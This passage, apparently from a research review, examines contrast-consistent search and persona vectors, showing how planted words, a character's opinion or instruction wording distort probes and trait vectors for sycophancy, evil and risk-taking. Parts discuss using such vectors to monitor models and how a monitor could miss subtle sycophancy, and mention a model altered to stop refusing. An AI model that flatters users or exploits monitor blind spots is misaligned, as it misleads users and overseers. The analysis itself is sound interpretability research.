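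When the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, this agreement seems to be informative if it arises from varied questions, and much less so if it arises from a sentence that the researcher put in every prompt. Under the plain multiple-choice format, Braun found that steering was more reliable on datasets with more agreement. He takes such agreement as a sign that a single direction represents the behaviour well. However, adding instructions to the prompts increased the agreement without improving steering.

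### Irrelevant words in the prompt

An earlier experiment showed how a single irrelevant word can change what a probe finds. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which looks for a model's knowledge without using labels. For each question, researchers write two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtract the average activation for each ending, then train a probe p to give the two versions opposite and confident answers. The loss for each question is

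[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two versions. The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is 0 if one of them is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms 0. If h is whether a question mentions an animal, the probe has a perfect loss but detects only mentions of animals. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them.

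In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Before these words were added, CCS and two other methods that don't use labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, identified the sentiment well. Afterwards, their accuracy on sentiment was 50%, no better than guessing. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering instead separated "Banana" from "Shed". CCS did so perfectly from many random starting points but not from others.

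At first this looks impossible, because both versions of a question end in the same added word, which should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A simple model explains the result. Let the difference between the two versions be

d = t + y·u + s·z.

Here t is the difference between the endings "positive" and "negative", and u is the difference due to whether the ending fits the review. The sign y is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and s is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The term z is nonzero if the model represents the ending differently depending on the added word. Subtracting the averages removes t but leaves y·u + s·z. If z is longer than u, the first principal component lies along z and separates the questions by the added word.

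Labels solve this problem because "Banana" and "Shed" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so subtracting the average d over negative reviews from the average over positive ones gives 2u. Consistent with this, a probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments. Labels would not help with the formality pair, because email always occurs on the formal side.

### A character's opinion

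Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and said she thought the review was positive or negative, with the opinion chosen at random. All three methods without labels predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The effect also appeared in the instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL, but it was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

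This does not show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each prompt ends with "positive" or "negative", and Alice's opinion uses one of the same two words. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may only detect whether the two words match. This is a different form of Barenholtz's concern about vocabulary. An average of word vectors could not detect a match, but a simple comparison of the two words could, without involving beliefs.

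A subtler version removed the stated opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. About half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then predicted her wrong answers for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic, so an implied opinion had a less general effect than a stated one.

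In their most realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used three reasonable prompts, with no planted features, for a set of questions about common misconceptions. In Chinchilla, the prompts that asked for literal and careful answers gave better accuracy than the default prompt, whether or not they attributed the answers to a professor. The differences were less systematic in other models. A researcher with labels could choose the best prompt, but these methods are meant to work where no labels exist.

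### Later tests of planted features

One proposed remedy is to group the pairs before subtracting the averages. Laurito and colleagues (2024) did this by clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. In the model above, the average difference is t + z for questions with "Banana" and t − z for those with "Shed". Subtracting each group's own average removes both t and z and leaves the sentiment. This works only if the clusters divide the pairs by planted word. If they divide them by sentiment, the same step removes u, which the researcher wanted to find.

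Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on less artificial features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. For each problem, they randomly picked one of the two solutions and altered it. Depending on the version of the experiment, a character agreed with that solution, it had extra punctuation, or it was in the past or future tense.

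The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and changing the tense did so by at most 2. So the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found persists in a newer model, but many irrelevant features do little harm. Canavan and colleagues also tried normalising clusters separately on some of their tests, which did not change their overall conclusions.

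They then used political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. The same was true when the prompt asked about correctness, except for answers from ensembles of probes based on principal components. A probe may therefore follow a strong feature of the text even when the prompt asks about something else.

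Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient, meaning most prominent in the model's activations. However, they infer salience mainly from how often the methods fail, so salience cannot yet predict which features will make the methods fail. Measuring each feature's share of the variation in the activations before training any probe would give a prediction that the experiments could test.

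## The model's own answers under opposite instructions

Researchers can also compute the vector from a model's answers as it acts out a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Persona Vectors*, for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They tell a chat model to show the trait and then its opposite, and take the difference of means between the two sets of answers. The details below come from later studies that repeat or adapt their procedure, chiefly Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

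### From a trait to a vector

For each trait, a large language model writes five pairs of opposite system prompts, which are instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. It also writes scoring instructions for another language model that acts as a judge, and 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers each question ten times under each system prompt, so 20 questions and five prompts give 1,000 answers for each side of the pairs.

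Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, ran their own version of the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For empathy, for example, one system prompt tells the model to respond with deep understanding and compassion, and its opposite tells it to stick to facts and dismiss the person's feelings. One question is how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job. They used all 40 questions but took only one answer for each combination of system prompt and question, which gave 400 answers per trait.

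The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept answers to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the negative prompts that scored below 50. They averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, then took the difference of means.

Chen and colleagues chose the answer tokens after comparing them with positions in the prompt. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got a different ranking. They gave Llama 3.3 70B descriptions of 406 fictional characters, each scored on five personality traits, and fitted directions to the scores. To test steering, they had the model choose the five statements from a list of ten that suited it best. The direction from the average over the prompt shifted these choices most reliably, followed by the direction from the answers, while the direction from the last prompt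 token failed.

The test may have favoured the prompt average. The descriptions came from the model's explanations of its answers to a personality questionnaire, and the ten statements were questionnaire items too. A direction computed from the descriptions' own tokens could therefore match the wording of the test.

### Evidence from steering and monitoring

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if its judged score was below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points with it. By this rule, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the other traits already scored 70 or more without steering, including all nine traits of a good AI agent, such as resourcefulness. The small gains on those traits are weak evidence about the vectors, because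 the scores had little room to rise.

How well steering works also depends on the trait. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors for bullet points and formal tone were among the most effective in both models tested, while those for rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective. An average over tokens would capture a formal tone more easily than a rhyme, because tone affects most of the words in a text and rhyme only a few. Other text in the prompt can also override a vector. When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength.

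Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to monitor changes during fine-tuning and to filter training data. Karny and colleagues used them to show people designing a chatbot how it might behave, by scoring the last token of its system prompt along each vector. Participants' expectations differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, but this doesn't show that the scores predicted the chatbot's behaviour any better than the participants did.

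### Acting out a trait and depicting it

A model instructed to be sycophantic praises the user's bad poem itself, whereas a story describes a character praising a friend's. A vector computed from the model's answers comes from the setting where researchers want to use it, in which the model writes the assistant's turn of a chat in its own words. In a small preliminary experiment, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) changed a model's persona only while the model wrote its own turns. The model's activations on the user's turns hardly changed along the direction associated with the persona. A model may therefore hold a role mainly while it writes, and reading a story might not produce the same state.

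Stories cover more situations than these answers do. The 1,200 stories per emotion in Claude's set start from 100 premises, while the 1,000 answers per side respond to only 20 questions, with 50 answers each. Assuming the same correlation of 0.5 that made the stories equivalent to about 185 independent ones, the answers are equivalent to 1,000/25.5, or about 39 independent answers. The questions' own topics cancel, but the vector will still include anything peculiar to how the trait shows up in those 20 cases.

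In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted trait vectors from base models, which have no assistant role to play. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's wallet. Most of the resulting vectors also steered the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so depicting a trait and acting it out must share at least part of a direction.

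They also tried two other formats for evil, dialogues in which Alex speaks and short stories about him. In OLMo-3-7B, the description, dialogue and story vectors raised the evil score by 10 to 13 points on average, yet every pair had a cosine below 0.5. Small samples may explain part of the low similarity, because only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the judge, compared with 28% for stories and 72% for descriptions. Assuming each format started with 100 pairs, the estimates from the 1,036 story contrasts imply that sampling error alone would lower the cosine between the description and dialogue vectors only to about 0.7 to 0.9, so the format probably matters too, even though all three formats depict the same man.

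Kocielnik and colleagues come closest to comparing the two sources in the same assistants. In four models, they built vectors for risk-taking from descriptions of people and from answers each model gave in a risk-seeking or cautious role. They tested the vectors on questionnaires and on two games, in which the player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. In 31 of 40 questionnaire tests, these vectors changed the answers clearly more than random directions did, but they did not change play by that much in any of the 40 game tests. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games changed play in all 16 tests, though they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

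So answers are not always closer to the behaviour of interest. A sycophantic or rude answer is itself an example of the behaviour, but an answer about how one would plan a holiday only describes risk-taking. This result doesn't show how well the original method works, because Kocielnik and colleagues used 12 questions written for other personality traits, took one answer to each and had no judge.

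A model may also refuse to act out a trait. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to give any answers that showed the trait, so Zeng and colleagues had none to average. They instead took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model, and it steered the original model towards evil. Researchers who use stories can choose another writer than the model they are studying, although leading models often refuse to write such stories too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues drafted theirs with a model that had been altered to stop it refusing, then edited them by hand.

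### How the instruction reaches the answers

The instructions that produce the two sets of answers usually name or paraphrase the trait. In Kocielnik and colleagues' version, one instruction describes the model as "cautious and risk-averse". When asked about a looming deadline under that instruction, Qwen2.5-7B answered that it would be methodical "given my cautious and risk-averse nature". Some studies, including *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), keep the trait's name out of the questions, but their instructions still ask for the trait.

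As with the prompts for emotion stories, the instruction can affect the activations even if the answer never repeats it. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, measured how long such an influence lasts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. He gave the model descriptions of personas such as an engineer or a counsellor and looked for words typical of each persona, like "scalability", in the first 80 tokens of 24 answers. Such a word appeared in 16 answers when the prompt included the description and in 1 when it didn't. When he subtracted the persona's effect from one layer's activation at the last prompt token, 15 answers still contained such a word. He concludes that the model keeps using the persona text through attention as it writes.

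Suppose activations at the answer tokens differ between the two sets of answers by u + i, where u comes from the trait as the answers express it and i comes from the instruction. If u and i are perpendicular and equally long, the resulting vector has a cosine of 0.71 with u, however many answers are used. Using five phrasings of the instruction weakens effects specific to one phrasing, but not effects that all five share. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors still steer well when a different model writes the instructions. This supports using the method for steering, but it does not show that the vectors point in the same direction.

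A direct control would be to have the model reread the same answers without the instruction and compute the vector again. In the toy example, this gives u, and subtracting it from the first vector gives i. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for persona vectors, although it would need little compute. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) already feeds finished answers back through the model to record activations, so the control only requires a second pass without the system prompt. Researchers could also swap the instructions, so that the model rereads its sycophantic answers after the instruction to be honest. If the vector depends on the instruction rather than the answer, it is a poor detector of sycophancy.

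The component i may partly reflect the words of the instruction, which would be error, and partly reflect the model's being in the role, which a persona vector is supposed to capture. A model fine-tuned to flatter its users could help separate the two, because it flatters them without an instruction. If the vector responds more strongly to that model's answers than to the original model's, it must be detecting more than an instruction.

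### Differences in length and tone

The answers can differ in ways that neither the instructions nor the questions control. In the risk-seeking role, Qwen2.5-7B began its answer about a free afternoon with "Oh, I love a good free afternoon!" In the cautious role, it began with a long, formal sentence about spending time safely and predictably. A vector built from many such answers would include enthusiasm and informality. Kocielnik and colleagues' vector evidently affects much more than risk-taking, since it raised the model's self-reported scores on all five personality traits they measured. These included conscientiousness, even though the risk-seeking answers described a lack of planning.

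The researchers limited every answer to 160 tokens, so answers that reached the limit were the same length. They also built 12 directions for surface features such as numbers, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed these from the steering vectors. After this, the vectors from descriptions of risk-takers and from acted answers together kept about two thirds of their effect on the questionnaires. This control is useful because it quantifies the confounds, but none of the 12 directions was for enthusiasm.

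In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the model only reads prepared text, 200 pairs of sentences per trait matched for length, topic and syntax, so the vector doesn't come from acting out the trait. A compromise would be to have another model rewrite the acted answers in the same tone and to the same length, then feed them back to the model under study.

### What the judge keeps

The judge removes answers in which the model ignored the instruction or refused. Kocielnik and colleagues did not use a judge, so they kept answers in which OLMo-3-7B said it was an AI and had no personal experiences. But a judge that scores how strongly an answer expresses a trait may also favour answers that state the trait outright.

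Suppose half of the positive answers state the trait openly and the rest show it only in the advice they give. If the judge passes 90% of the open answers and 30% of the subtle ones, three quarters of the remaining answers are open. Let u be the component for the trait and e the component for openness, perpendicular to u and of equal length, and suppose the negative answers lack e. Filtering then changes the vector from u + 0.5e to u + 0.75e, and its cosine with u falls from 0.89 to 0.80. A monitor that uses this vector could miss subtle sycophancy, which is the kind most important to detect.

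Filtering can also unbalance the topics, as with Ogunlana's emotion stories. For instance, if the model refuses to give harmful answers to medical questions, only its harmless answers to them remain, and the contrast then partly reflects medicine. *Persona Vectors in Games* prevents this by keeping an answer only if its opposite also passes the filter. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* selects answers with scores at least 50 points apart, which gives a cleaner contrast but favours extreme cases even more.

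Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge matters by replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each of four traits, the vectors from the two judges had a cosine of about 0.93 or higher, so the choice had little effect on the direction, though both judges may share a preference for explicit answers. The choice had more effect on the steering results. The dialogue vector for evil was the weakest of the three formats on average by GPT-4.1-mini's scores and the strongest by DeepSeek's.

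Researchers could measure the effect of selection by building one vector from positive answers that score between 50 and 70 and another from those that score above 90, using the same questions for both. If the second vector detects only blatant cases in new conversations, the filter has narrowed the concept.
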